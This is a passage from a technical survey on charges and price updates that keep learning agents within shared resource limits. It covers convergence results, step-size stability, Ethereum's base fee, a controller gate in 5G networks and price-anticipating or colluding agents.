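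Forgetting at a fixed rate also has a drawback. In the running example, with β = 0.05 and α = 0.005, the charge stops changing when the 0.5% it loses each round equals the amount overuse adds. This happens at a charge of 9.9 and total use of 101, so use stays permanently one unit over the limit.

### Charging for harm as agents learn

If overuse does gradual harm, the designer may care more about the total harm than about an exact limit. It can then set each agent's charge to the harm that the agent currently does to others, and keep adjusting it as behaviour changes. Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design*, proposed this update:

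next charge = (1 − w) × charge + w × externality.

The externality is the extra cost to society of a little more use by the agent, minus the extra cost to the agent itself. The weight w, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the charge moves. The charge is a Pigouvian tax. The designer recalculates it from observed behaviour and so does not have to predict the equilibrium.

Suppose total use of X does harm of (X − 100)²/2 once it exceeds 100, and none of this harm falls on the agents. One more unit of use then does X − 100 of harm. If w is 0.05 and the agents best-respond, the charge rises from 0 to 5, 7.25 and 8.26, and settles at 9.1, with total use at 109. This level of use maximizes the agents' benefits minus the harm, but it is 9 units over the limit.

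If the harm curves ten times as sharply, the charge settles at 9.9 and total use at 101, as they did with forgetting, because the two updates have the same form. A charge with forgetting settles where it would if the designer were charging for harm that curves at a rate of β/α. A designer who chooses a forgetting rate is therefore also choosing, perhaps unknowingly, how much a small overshoot matters.

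The agents are learning while the charge changes, and each process could disrupt the other. This paper and its successor, *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025), address this by separating the two *timescales*. Both the agents and the designer take smaller steps as time passes, but the designer's steps shrink faster. For example, the agents' step in round k could be k^(−0.6) and the designer's k^(−0.9). The agents then move about 8 times as fast as the charge in round 1,000 and 63 times as fast in round 1,000,000. Because the charge is almost constant from the agents' perspective, they have time to get close to the equilibrium for that charge, and the designer sees behaviour that is nearly settled.

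Maheshwari and colleagues first show that the process can stop only at the social optimum. When it stops, each agent's charge equals its externality, so the agent's own extra cost plus the charge equals the extra cost to society, and the agent makes the choice a planner would want. The result requires that each set of charges has a unique equilibrium, that this equilibrium changes smoothly with the charges, and that the social cost curves upwards. Under these conditions, only one set of charges matches the externalities.

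Whether the process gets there is a separate matter. The 2025 paper gives these sufficient conditions:

- The steps shrink in the way just described.
- With the charges held constant, the agents' learning leads to the equilibrium from any starting point.
- If the agents were always at equilibrium, the charges alone would converge.
- Neither the charges nor the agents' use grow without limit.

The researchers prove convergence from any starting point for games with quadratic costs in which each agent's cost depends on a weighted sum of the others' choices. The proof requires that the effects between agents be symmetric and not too strong, and that the learning rule meet a technical condition. For road tolls, they prove convergence only from starting points close enough to the optimum. Both results hold in the limit, and the researchers don't state how long convergence takes.

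The paper also shows why a more obvious method can get stuck. A designer could estimate how total travel time changes with each toll and adjust the tolls to reduce it. Suppose two roads each take x hours when a fraction x of the traffic uses them. Splitting the traffic evenly gives an average trip of half an hour. If one toll exceeds the other by more than 1, everyone takes the cheaper road and the average trip is an hour. A small change in either toll then affects nobody's choice, so the estimated change in travel time is zero and the tolls stay the same. The externality update does better because it raises the toll on the crowded road and lowers the toll on the empty one until both settle at one half.

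The information the designer needs depends on the game. In general, the designer needs the slope of each agent's own cost at its current choice, which a self-interested agent may not want to reveal. For road tolls, the designer needs only each road's traffic and how quickly delay rises with it. In the running example, each agent's benefit depends only on its own use, so total use and the harm function are enough.

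The assumption about learning is the most demanding. It holds for several learning rules in some well-studied classes of games, but it may not hold for an arbitrary agent. Shrinking steps also make the system slow to respond to change. With a designer's step of k^(−0.9), if the externality jumps to a new level in round 10,000 and stays there, the charge takes about 3,100 rounds to close half the gap. If agents come and go or a developer retrains them, it is better to keep the step above some minimum, even though the charge will then never settle completely.

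### The charge as an extra player

One can also analyse the price update by adding a player who chooses the charge and whose payoff is the charge multiplied by overuse. This player gains by raising the charge when use exceeds the limit and by lowering it when use is below the limit. A small step in the direction that raises its payoff is the price update. At an equilibrium of the enlarged game, the agents are at Rosen's equilibrium with equal weights.

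At this equilibrium in the running example, each agent uses 10 units and the charge is 10. Overuse is then zero, so the extra player earns nothing at any charge. This makes convergence harder to prove, because the extra player has no incentive to return to a charge of 10 after a small disturbance.

*Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour, 2025) deals with this by adding a small term that discourages high charges. This term acts as a forgetting term in the price update. It shrinks over time, which removes the permanent overuse that a constant forgetting rate would cause.

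After each round, an agent sees its own cost and the amount of overuse, but not the other agents' choices or the formula for its own cost. It therefore has to experiment, adding a small random amount to its intended use to find out whether using more would lower its cost.

Suppose an agent in the running example uses 10 units at a charge of 5. Its payoff is 100, and each further unit would add about 5. Its payoff would be 100.495 at 10.1 units and 99.495 at 9.9 units. With *one-point* feedback, the agent estimates the slope from a single payoff by multiplying that payoff by the deviation from 10 units and dividing by the variance of the deviations. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the two estimates are about 1,005 and −995. Their average is 5, which is correct, but the agent needs many trials before the average is reliable. With *two-point* feedback, the agent also learns its payoff at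 10 units, and it uses the difference between the two payoffs in place of the single payoff. The estimates are then 4.95 and 5.05.

Agents converge faster with two-point feedback than with one-point feedback. The expected squared distance from equilibrium falls almost as fast as t^(−1/2) with two-point feedback and t^(−1/4) with one-point, where t is the number of rounds. Halving the typical distance therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds with two-point feedback and 256 times as many with one-point. At the best known rates without a shared limit, it would take only 4 and 16 times as many, respectively.

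Tatarenko and Kamgarpour believe these are the first proven rates for agents that learn a shared-limit equilibrium from payoffs alone. The rates improve slightly, to almost t^(−4/15) and to t^(−4/7), if no agent is at the limit of what it can do individually. They are upper bounds, so actual learning may be faster, and the researchers say part of their analysis is loose.

The result has an advantage over the bound on cumulative overuse, because distance from equilibrium counts deviations in both directions. Agents that alternate between 200 and 0 units never get closer to equilibrium, so they could not satisfy this guarantee. But the result requires stricter assumptions. The limits must be linear in the agents' use, and costs must be *strongly monotone*, which roughly means that each agent's own diminishing returns outweigh the effects agents have on one another. All agents must also use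 the prescribed step sizes and work from the same charge. Two-point feedback further requires each agent to learn its payoff when everyone makes their intended choice at once, though the researchers mention that an agent could use its payoff from the previous round instead.

### Letting agents propose the price

Garjani, Shokri and Kebriaei (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Mechanism Design with Stochastic Dynamic Stability*, have the agents set the price themselves. Each agent i requests an amount xᵢ, which it receives, and proposes a price pᵢ. Let p̄ be the average price that the other agents propose. For N agents in the running example, agent i pays

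½(pᵢ − p̄)² − pᵢ(X − C)/(N − 1) + [N/(N − 1)] × p̄ × (xᵢ − C/N),

plus an amount that depends only on the other agents.

The squared term penalizes an agent for proposing a price different from the others'. The middle term rewards it for proposing a higher price when total use exceeds the limit. The last term charges it for using more than an equal share, mostly at the price that others propose, so it gains little by proposing a low price.

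The payment is lowest when the agent proposes

pᵢ = p̄ + (X − C)/(N − 1).

This is a price update in which each of the ten agents does best by proposing the average of the others' prices plus a ninth of the overuse. The proposed prices can be equal only when overuse is zero, and in the running example they settle at 10.

At equilibrium, the allocation maximizes total benefit and the payments sum to zero. With the unequal agents, each keen agent uses 14 units and pays about 45, while each of the others uses 6 and receives about 45. Like VCG, the scheme guarantees only that no agent ends up below zero. If the agents shared the damage from overuse, a keen agent would end up with 197.5 under no scheme but only about 193 under this one.

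Garjani and colleagues derive the payment from a list of conditions on a general quadratic formula, which makes their approach easier to adapt than a formula designed for one application. However, their general proof that the equilibrium is unique has a gap, because it requires a certain matrix to be strictly negative in every direction, while their condition for maximum benefit makes it zero in the direction where all agents raise their prices together. A direct check of the running example still finds only one equilibrium.

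Garjani and colleagues also give a learning algorithm for agents that are uncertain about their own benefits. In each round, the manager announces the totals, and each agent estimates its benefit from random samples. The agent then calculates a best response, with a penalty for moving far from its previous choice, and moves part of the way toward it. They prove *mean-square convergence*, meaning that the expected squared distance from equilibrium approaches zero.

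This requires the joint best response to be *non-expansive*, meaning that the responses to two starting points are never further apart than the points themselves. This holds for simple quadratic benefits if the penalty for moving is large enough. The number of samples must also grow by a constant factor every round. At 1% growth, round 400 needs about 50 times as many samples as the first, which is manageable. At 5%, it needs nearly 300 million times as many, which is realistic only for an agent that can simulate its own benefits with little computation.

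In a simulation, 50 electric-vehicle users chose routes and charging stations in a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota. The algorithm's distance from the optimum fell to a ten-millionth of its initial value in 400 rounds. However, all the users followed the algorithm, and the convergence proof does not cover agents that learn differently or foresee how their proposals will affect later prices.

### Payments that fade away

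If the outcome the designer wants is already an equilibrium, the designer may only have to pay agents to find it. Maheshwari and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Zhang and others on guiding no-regret learners to a chosen equilibrium, and note that its method requires the designer to solve an optimization problem every round. A version of the running example shows why the payments can fade.

When every agent pays 20 for each unit of total overuse, the agents can settle at 10 units each or at an unequal split, with five using 20 units and five using none. To move them from the unequal split to the equal one, the designer offers a payment to any agent that uses exactly 10 units. The payment covers what the agent gives up by switching to 10 units, given what the others are using, plus a small bonus.

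An agent with no units would gain a benefit of 150 from using 10 but pay 200 for the overuse, so it needs a payment of 50 to make this worthwhile. An agent with 20 units would give up 50 by using 10 instead, so it also needs 50. No agent needs more than 50. Once the other nine all use 10 units, using 10 is already an agent's best choice, and the designer pays only the bonus.

Now let the bonus be a. Each round in which an agent departs from 10 units adds at least a to its regret, so an agent with total regret R departs in at most R/a rounds. A smaller bonus costs less but allows more departures, and each departure can require the designer to pay up to 50 to each of the other nine agents.

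Because R grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, the designer can shrink the bonus as T increases, and both the departures and the average payment fall towards zero, though they may fall slowly. For agents that apply Hedge to whole-number choices from 0 to 20, R is at most about 260√T. With the best choice of bonus, the designer pays each agent an average of at most about 22 a round over a million rounds, and at most about 7 over a hundred million. A fixed total budget is not enough in general, because a learner can forgo any fixed sum and its average regret will still fall to zero.

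Without the charge for overuse, the designer could not phase out the payments. Even when the other nine agents use 10 units each, an agent would gain 50 by using 20, so the designer would have to pay each agent 50 in every round. Steering payments can therefore help agents share a limited resource better, but they do not replace the charge that gives agents a reason to stay within the limit.

No method in this section keeps total use within the limit in every round, so a capacity still needs an admission check. The table compares what each method requires and guarantees.

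| Method | Assumptions | What the designer observes | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price update with a fixed step size | A high enough charge brings use within the limit, at once or after a fixed delay | Total use | Average overuse falls as 1/T; underuse offsets overuse |
| Price update with forgetting (Tampubolon and colleagues) | Agents use Hedge with a matching step size; the limits leave some room | Load on each resource | Expected average overuse falls as 1/√n; underuse offsets overuse |
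| Externality update (Maheshwari and colleagues) | Learning converges at any constant charge; the charge moves ever more slowly than the agents | Use, and the slopes of social and private costs | Convergence to the social optimum, from any start or only from nearby; no rate |
| Charge as an extra player (Tatarenko and Kamgarpour) | Strongly monotone costs and linear limits; agents follow the algorithm | Overuse | Expected squared distance from equilibrium falls almost as fast as t^(−1/4) or t^(−1/2) |
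| Quadratic payments (Garjani and colleagues) | Non-expansive best responses and growing samples; agents follow the algorithm | Requests and proposed prices | Mean-square convergence to the allocation with the highest total benefit; payments sum to zero there |
| Steering payments | No-regret learners; the target is already an equilibrium | Each agent's use, and what each would earn from its alternatives | Departures from the target and average payments both fall to zero |

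## Why the system may not settle, and how to make it

The bound on cumulative overuse holds no matter how widely total use swings from round to round. Whether the swings die out depends on the step size and on how sharply and quickly the agents respond.

### The largest safe step

In the running example, total use is 200 − 10p, so the price update moves a charge of p to p + β(100 − 10p). Let e be the gap between the charge and the shadow price of 10. Subtracting 10 from both sides gives

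next e = (1 − 10β) × e.

The gap shrinks if 1 − 10β lies between −1 and 1, which requires β to be below 0.2. At β = 0.1, the gap disappears in a single round. At 0.15, the charge overshoots but still settles, because each gap is half the size of the last. At 0.2, a charge that starts at zero never settles and alternates between 0 and 20, while total use alternates between 200 and 0.

Delay makes this worse. Suppose the designer's reading of total use is one round old. The correction then depends on the previous gap:

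next e = e − 10β × (previous e).

The gap now shrinks to zero only if β is below 0.1, half the earlier limit. At exactly 0.1, a charge that starts at zero cycles through 0, 0, 10, 20, 20, 10. With a delay of k rounds, 10β must be below 2 sin(π/(4k + 2)), so a four-round delay lowers the limit on β to about 0.035. With that delay and β = 0.05, cumulative overuse stays bounded but total use never settles.

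Agents can also respond more sharply than they do in the running example. Suppose each agent uses 20/(1 + exp(p − 10)) units at a charge of p. It uses nearly 20 units when the charge is well below 10 and nearly none when it is well above. The shadow price is still 10, but total use near that charge falls by 50 units per unit of charge instead of 10. The step size must therefore be below 2/50 = 0.04. The table shows what happens at a step size of 0.05.

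| Round | Charge | Total use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 200 |
| 2 | 5.00 | 198.7 |
| 3 | 9.93 | 103.4 |
| 4 | 10.10 | 95.0 |
| 8 | 10.50 | 75.6 |
| 9 | 9.28 | 134.6 |
| 14 | 11.76 | 29.4 |
| 15 | 8.23 | 170.9 |

By round 3 the charge is within 0.1 of the shadow price, so a designer who stopped watching then would think the system had settled. After that, the charge alternates between too high and too low, and each gap from the shadow price is at first about 1.5 times the last. The gaps stop growing when total use alternates between about 29 and 171.

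Average use stays at 100 units, and cumulative overuse stays between about 164 and 236 units. The agents lose little benefit, averaging 108.3 a round instead of the 113.9 they would get at a steady 10 units, but a server that fails above 100 units goes down every second round.

### When the slope condition applies

The *response curve* gives total use at each level of the charge. Suppose that it is smooth and strictly decreasing, that it crosses the shared limit at some positive charge, and that agents respond at once. The price update then converges from any starting charge if

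β × (steepest slope of the response curve) < 2.

Each update multiplies the gap between the current charge and the shadow price by 1 − β × (the average slope of the curve between them). This factor lies between −1 and 1, so the gap shrinks. If the slope meets the condition only at the shadow price, small disturbances die out but large ones may not.

If the response curve has a jump, no step size will make the system settle. Suppose every agent values each of its 20 units at exactly 10. Total use is then 200 at any charge below 10 and zero at any charge above, so the charge keeps crossing 10. A smaller β keeps the charge closer to 10, but total use still swings between 200 and zero. Jobs that agents cannot split produce similar jumps, and so do lump fines, because agents start to comply when the fine reaches a particular size.

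The condition also fails if the response curve rises anywhere. Agents might, for example, take a higher charge as a sign that it will rise further, and bring their work forward. If the curve is rising where it crosses the limit, the gap grows near that crossing, however small β is. If the same charge allows several equilibria, there is no single response curve to measure, and a small change in the charge can move the agents from one equilibrium to another.

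Memory of past rounds can be just as damaging. Suppose the agents that value every unit at 10 use Hedge, with learning rate γ, to choose between 20 units and none. Hedge smooths out the jump, but the agents' use keeps rising while the charge is below 10, and the charge keeps rising while use is above 100, so both overshoot. Near the shadow price, the swings grow at any step size β, by a factor of √(1 + 1000γβ) each round. With γ = 0.001 and β = 0.05, they double about every 28 rounds.

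If the agents forget quickly enough that their scores lose more than a fraction 1000γβ of their value each round (5% here), the swings die out and total use settles at 100.

Strong monotonicity, which Tatarenko and Kamgarpour's convergence rates also require, rules out rising sections and multiple equilibria together. Let mᵢ be the value of the next unit to agent i, before any charge. The game is strongly monotone with constant μ > 0 if, for any two sets of choices x and y,

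Σ [mᵢ(x) − mᵢ(y)] × (xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ −μ Σ (xᵢ − yᵢ)².

There is then exactly one equilibrium for each charge, and raising the charge never increases total use. The slope of the response curve is at most N/μ for N agents. In the running example, the value of the next unit falls by 1 with each unit used, so μ = 1 and the slope is at most 10. For the sharper response, μ = 0.2 and the slope is at most 50. In both cases, the steepest slope equals the bound.

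A designer who knows how fast the value of the next unit falls can therefore set β below 2μ/N without measuring anything, even if the agents affect one another's payoffs. Doubling the number of agents halves the largest safe step. But the formula describes only the equilibrium at each charge, which agents may take many rounds to reach.

*Passivity*, a condition from control theory, accounts for the time agents take to respond. It models a learner as a device whose input is a charge and whose output is an amount of use. The device is passive if it never releases more of a suitably defined energy than it has stored and received. A loop of passive devices cannot create energy, and if one of them also steadily loses energy, the loop comes to rest.

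Suppose each agent in the running example continuously adjusts its use at the rate kᵢ(20 − xᵢ − p), while the charge changes at the rate β(X − 100). Let

V = Σ (xᵢ − 10)²/(2kᵢ) + (p − 10)²/(2β).

The terms that link use to the charge cancel, much as they do in Tampubolon and colleagues' proof, and V changes at the rate −Σ (xᵢ − 10)². V therefore falls until every agent uses 10 units, however fast or slow each one is. Each agent has its own term in V, so the designer can add another passive learner without redoing the proof.

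This argument assumes continuous adjustment. When agents and charges update in rounds, β is limited again. For example, if every agent moves the same fixed fraction of the way towards its best response to the last charge, β must be below 0.1, whatever the fraction. Delays can also destroy passivity. The designer usually has no formula for a trained network's stored energy, and so has to assume passivity and test it.

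### Learners that overreact together

A *congestion game* is one in which agents choose among resources that become worse to use as more agents use them. The agents always reach an equilibrium if they switch one at a time, each to a better choice, but they may not if they all switch at once. For example, when there are two resources, two agents that start on the same one will both switch to the other, find it just as crowded, and switch back.

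The multiplicative weights method makes agents change their choices less abruptly. Each agent chooses at random, and after every round it reduces the probability of each option according to that option's cost. It multiplies the probability by either (1 − ε × cost) or, in the form Hedge uses, (1 − ε)^cost, where ε is the learning rate. It then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* that the first form converges to a Nash equilibrium in every congestion game, provided each agent starts with some chance of choosing every option. The learning rates can be constant and differ between agents, as long as the multipliers stay positive.

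The second form can cycle forever, even with two agents and two identical resources. When the resources differ, it can also produce *Li-Yorke chaos*, in which there are cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points whose paths repeatedly come together and separate. Palaiopanos and colleagues used an extreme learning rate (ε above 0.9999) in their cycling example, so that result alone would not worry a designer whose agents learn slowly.

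In *The Route to Chaos in Routing Games*, Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues (2019) showed that slow learning does not guarantee that a system will settle. They studied a very large number of users who choose between two routes, each with a delay proportional to its traffic. For any fixed learning rate, however small, the users no longer converge once total traffic exceeds a certain level.

If the two routes are identical, each round multiplies a small departure from an even split by 1 − a/4, where a grows with both the learning rate and total traffic. The even split is stable only while a is below 8, which is the same slope condition as before. At a = 10, about 86% of users crowd onto one route in one round and onto the other in the next, and the average delay is about 50% above the minimum. At a = 20, over 99% do so, and the average delay is almost double the minimum.

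Every equilibrium in these games is efficient, so a designer who looked only at equilibria would see nothing to correct. Average traffic on each route also equals its equilibrium value, just as average use stays at 100 in the steep example. A congestion charge that rises with traffic could make the swings worse, because it steepens the costs users respond to.

When the equilibrium split is uneven, heavy enough traffic leads to chaos. Chotibut and colleagues extend their results to more routes, curved delay functions and finite numbers of agents. If traffic is constant, a learning rate that shrinks over time eventually restores the usual guarantees, but inefficient swings may last a very long time first. If traffic keeps growing, the swings may never end. However, a proof of Li-Yorke chaos does not show that most trajectories look erratic, because nearly all of them could still end in an ordinary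 cycle.

*Unpredictable Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2022) adds forgetting to the same two-route game. With an equilibrium split of 40 to 60 and no forgetting, behaviour becomes chaotic as users respond more sharply. If users discount past costs by 25% a round, chaos begins only at a much sharper response. At 50% there is no chaos, and the worst outcome is a cycle that repeats every two rounds.

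A system that cycles predictably has still not settled, and forgetting makes the equilibrium in the two-route game easier to destabilise. Users in that game overshoot because they react too strongly to the latest delays, and forgetting gives those delays more weight. For two identical routes, the limit on *a* falls from 8 without forgetting to 6 at a discount of 50%. Forgetting does help the Hedge learners with a slowly moving charge, because their accumulated scores cause the overshoot.

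### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, a public blockchain, has used a price update since 2021. Users pay for computation in units called *gas*, and the network groups their transactions into blocks. Each block has a target size and a hard maximum of twice the target. Every transaction pays a *base fee* per unit of gas, which the protocol destroys and adjusts after each block:

next fee = fee × [1 + ⅛ × (block size − target)/target].

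Ethereum's fee rises by 12.5% after a full block and falls by the same percentage after an empty one. *Transaction Fee Mechanism Design for the Ethereum Blockchain* (Roughgarden, 2020), written before Ethereum adopted this rule, called it somewhat arbitrary and recommended adjusting it over time.

The fee changes by percentages, so the slope condition is also stated in percentages. Small disturbances die out if demand falls by less than 16% for each 1% rise in the fee, where 16 is 2 divided by ⅛. Unlike the update in the running example, this rule measures overuse relative to the target, so the safe step does not shrink when demand and capacity grow together.

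Demand can still be far too sensitive to the fee when users place similar values on their transactions. Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, give an example with a target of 500 transactions per block and a maximum of 1,000. Before each block, 3,000 users arrive, willing to pay amounts spread evenly between 200 and 230. A fee of 225 would meet the target exactly, but from there a 1% rise in the fee cuts demand by about 45%. The fee alternates between pricing out almost everyone and almost no one, so blocks swing between full and empty indefinitely.

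Their convergence condition shows how much variation in users' valuations is enough. Suppose just enough users arrive to fill a block to its maximum, with valuations spread evenly around the market-clearing fee. The 12.5% rule then converges if the width of the spread is at least about 13.8% of that fee. If the width is below 12.5% of the fee, even a small disturbance grows.

Leonardos and colleagues also proved that for any fixed step size, some distribution of valuations makes the fee chaotic, so a designer can't choose a safe step size without knowing something about how users respond. Even then, the fee ends up within 12.5% of its market-clearing level, and most of the instability is in block sizes.

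Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that even when block sizes don't settle, their long-run average lies between the target and about 6.27% above it, whatever the users' valuations.

The overshoot occurs because the fee changes by percentages. A full block followed by an empty one multiplies the fee by 9/8 × 7/8, which leaves it 1.6% lower. Equal numbers of full and empty blocks would therefore push the fee steadily down and draw in more users. The fee stays level only when 53.1% of the blocks are full, which makes the average block 6.27% larger than the target. Smaller swings produce a smaller overshoot.

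Blocks averaged about 2.9% above the target until September 2022, when Ethereum changed how it selects the computers that create blocks. The excess then fell to about 2.0%. Leonardos and colleagues suggest that more regular or more frequent blocks may explain the fall, but they did not establish the cause, and the 2.0% average covers only a short period after the change.

They also show that under an exponential version of the rule, the average block size would exactly equal the target. The rule would multiply the fee by 9/8 after a full block and by 8/9 after an empty one, so the two changes would cancel. Individual block sizes could still swing. Ethereum can tolerate the swings because its hard maximum stops any block from exceeding twice the target, a size the network is meant to handle.

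The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, does not appear to change the rule. *From 60M to 200M*, a simulation of the upgrade, keeps the same update and half-full target, though half-full rises from 30 million to 100 million gas. By late November 2026, developers had activated the upgrade on one test network and scheduled it for another, but had set no date for the main network, according to The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026).

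The upgrade changes what users pay for. The Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) describes new costs for creating and accessing *state*, the stored data that transactions read and change. The Block reports that the network will meter state creation separately from ordinary computation. Separate metering makes sense because computation uses capacity in only one block, while new state accumulates.

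Base, a separate network that runs on top of Ethereum, has made its fee move much more slowly. According to Base's *configuration changelog*, the network raised the divisor for each fee adjustment to 125 in February 2026, while Ethereum uses 8. A block at twice its target now raises Base's fee by 0.8%. Small disturbances die out even if a 0.01% rise in the fee cuts demand by almost 2.5%, but the fee takes 87 consecutive blocks at twice the target to double, compared with 6 on Ethereum.

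Base also introduced a minimum fee in December 2025 and has since raised it several times. A fee that changes by small percentages takes a long time to rise from near zero, and a minimum shortens that time.

### A gate between two controllers

A designer can also leave the agents' incentives alone and control when their actions take effect. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *Taming the Agentic RAN*, tested this on real 5G network software with a simulated radio link. Two controllers shared 51 *resource blocks*, the units into which a base station divides its radio capacity. One raised the quota for a protected group of users to keep their delays low. The other lowered the cap on the total to save energy whenever too much capacity was idle.

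Both controllers followed simple fixed rules and acted every five seconds, in steps of two blocks. They could undo each other's work, because the second treated capacity added by the first as waste, and cutting it could bring back the delays. The loop from observation to visible effect took about seven seconds, so a controller could act again before the effect of its last action was visible.

The researchers then put a gate in front of the network. It rejected any change that would make the quotas exceed the cap, any change of less than one block, and any change to a setting that had already changed in the past eight seconds. The wait was longer than the feedback delay, so each accepted change could be based on feedback from earlier changes to the same setting.

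| Average over five runs | Fixed settings | Delay controller only | Both | Both, with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing in the cap after the first 40 seconds (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 8.4 | 0.4 |
| Swing in the cap in the second load cycle (blocks) | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Time protected users' delay was too long | 82.8% | 81.7% | 84.5% | 92.9% |
| Time other users' data rate was too low | 0.6% | 55.0% | 40.2% | 0.3% |

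The gate clearly steadied the cap and protected the other users, but the evidence that the waiting time did this is much weaker. Of the 548 changes the gate rejected, 537 would have made the quotas exceed the cap, and only 11 came too soon. A simple check that the quotas fit within the cap might have achieved most of the improvement by itself.

The evidence that the two controllers destabilised each other is also weaker than Natanzi and Tang suggest. The delay controller never changes the cap, so the cap could not move when that controller ran alone. They did not run the energy controller alone. The other users fared worse with one controller than with two, so conflict between the controllers cannot explain most of the harm to them.

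The gate did not help the protected users, whose delays were too long even more often than before. The researchers attribute the high rate of excessive delays in all four settings to noise in the simulated radio, but they could not fully explain the increase. Their convergence proof, which they only outline, guarantees a feasible allocation but not necessarily a good one.

Waiting between updates has a more predictable effect on a charge. With a four-round delay in the running example, a designer who updates the charge every round must keep β below 0.035. Updating it only every fifth round gives use time to respond fully to the last change, which raises the limit on β back to 0.2. However, the charge then stays wrong for at least five rounds after demand changes.

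### Measuring the response and choosing the step

To measure the response curve, the designer holds the charge at one level until total use stops changing, records that use, and moves to the next. For a capacity or a stock, starting with a high charge and working down is safer, with an admission check in place. Agents that learn slowly, like Perolat and colleagues' simulated foragers, need a long time at each level.

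The charge levels must be close together near the shadow price. With the sharper response, charges of 5 and 10 give total use of 198.7 and 100, which suggests a slope of about 20 and a limit on β of about 0.1. A designer who halved that limit for safety would choose a step size of 0.05, which makes total use alternate between 29 and 171. Charges of 9 and 10 give a slope of 46, much closer to the true value of 50.

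Measuring the slope between closer levels also takes more data. Suppose readings of total use have a standard deviation of 5. Measuring a slope of 10 with a standard error of 1 takes 50 rounds at each level if the levels are 1 apart, and 200 if they are 0.5 apart. It therefore takes fewer rounds to find the shadow price with a few widely spaced levels and then measure closely around it.

The designer finds the delay by changing the charge once and counting the rounds before resource use responds. The table shows how the delay limits the step size.

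| Delay (rounds) | Settles if β × slope is below | No overshoot if β × slope is at most | Limit on β at slope 10 | Limit on β at slope 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.062 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.035 | 0.007 |

These figures are exact when the response curve is a straight line. When it is curved and there is a delay, the slope at the shadow price shows only whether small disturbances die out. Half the settling limit is a reasonable choice for a budget, where some overshoot does no harm. A capacity requires the stricter limit in the third column and a charge that again starts high.

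The measurement goes out of date as agents learn, because practice can make them respond more sharply to the charge. If the charge swings, for example, agents that can postpone work will learn to save it for rounds when the charge is low. New agents also steepen the response curve. So does giving many agents the same model, because agents that value the resource similarly tend to stop using it at the same charge.

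Operators can detect approaching instability during ordinary operation by comparing deviations from the limit in successive rounds. If agents respond at once and the charge is near the shadow price, each round's deviation is about (1 − β × slope) times the last. Suppose use is 20 units over the limit in one round and 12 under it in the next. The ratio is −0.6, so β × slope is about 1.6, which is close to 2, the point at which deviations stop shrinking. Halving β reduces the product to 0.8, and the next deviation should then be about a fifth of the last, on the same side of the limit.

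If a smaller step would make the charge adjust too slowly, the designer can stagger the agents' reactions instead. Suppose each agent sees the new charge in only half the rounds, chosen at random, and otherwise repeats its last choice. With enough agents for the random choices to average out, the limit on β for the sharper response rises from 0.04 to 0.12. Total use would then settle at 100 with a step size of 0.05.

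## Agents that manipulate the penalty

A *price taker* acts as if it cannot affect the charge. A *price-anticipating* agent accounts for the fact that the charge depends on total use, including its own, so under the price update it can use less now to lower the next charge.

### Using less now to pay less later

Suppose the charge in the running example is 10, β is 0.05, and two rounds remain. A price taker uses 10 units in each round and keeps 50 a round after the charge. An agent that uses s fewer units in the first round loses s²/2 in that round. The charge in the second round then falls by 0.05s, which saves the agent about 0.5s on the 10 units it would have used anyway. Its best cut is 0.5 units, which leaves it about 0.125 better off than the price taker.

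If all ten agents agree to cut their use, every cut lowers the charge for everyone. Each agent does best by cutting its use by about 6.7 units. The charge then falls to 6.7, each agent uses 13.3 units in the second round, and each gains about 16.7 over the two rounds.

| Agents acting together | Gain for each at β = 0.05 | Total use next round | Gain for each at β = 0.1 | Total use next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
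| 1 | 0.13 | 100.3 | 0.51 | 101 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 107 | 16.7 | 133 |
| 10 | 16.7 | 133 | 100 | 200 |

The gain from manipulation grows with the step size β multiplied by the number of agents acting together. A company that runs five of the ten agents therefore has the same influence as five colluders. The charge settles fastest at β = 0.1, but that step size also lets a full cartel push the charge to zero in one round.

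At β = 0.05, the cartel uses 167 units over the two rounds, which is within a budget of 200, but a server that fails above 100 units still goes down in the second round.

Over a long run, a patient agent acting alone does best by using about 9.1 units every round. This holds the charge at 9.9 and gains the agent about 0.5 per round. The other nine agents use slightly more, and total use stays at 100. A patient cartel can give up 200 units in total to bring the charge to zero, then hold its use at 100 and pay nothing. The designer loses its revenue, but the limit holds as long as the cartel can stop its members from taking more.

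Refunds make collusion much more dangerous. If the designer divides each agent's payment among the other nine, the group pays nothing overall, however high the charge. A cartel that can enforce an agreement then uses 200 units every round, and only a hard cap would stop it.

*Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game* (Johari, Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2018) bounds the loss when agents anticipate prices but do not collude. Each user of a network link offers a sum of money and receives capacity in proportion to it. The outcome is the best possible when users take prices as given, but users who anticipate their effect on prices lose at most about 34% of the surplus when the link can expand at a rising cost. Earlier work put the maximum loss at 25% when capacity is fixed.

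Those are worst cases. With the five keen and five less keen agents from earlier, the same mechanism gives each keen agent 13.6 units instead of 14, and the total benefit falls from 1,580 to 1,579.2. Price anticipation alone is therefore a small problem for a designer with many agents of similar size.

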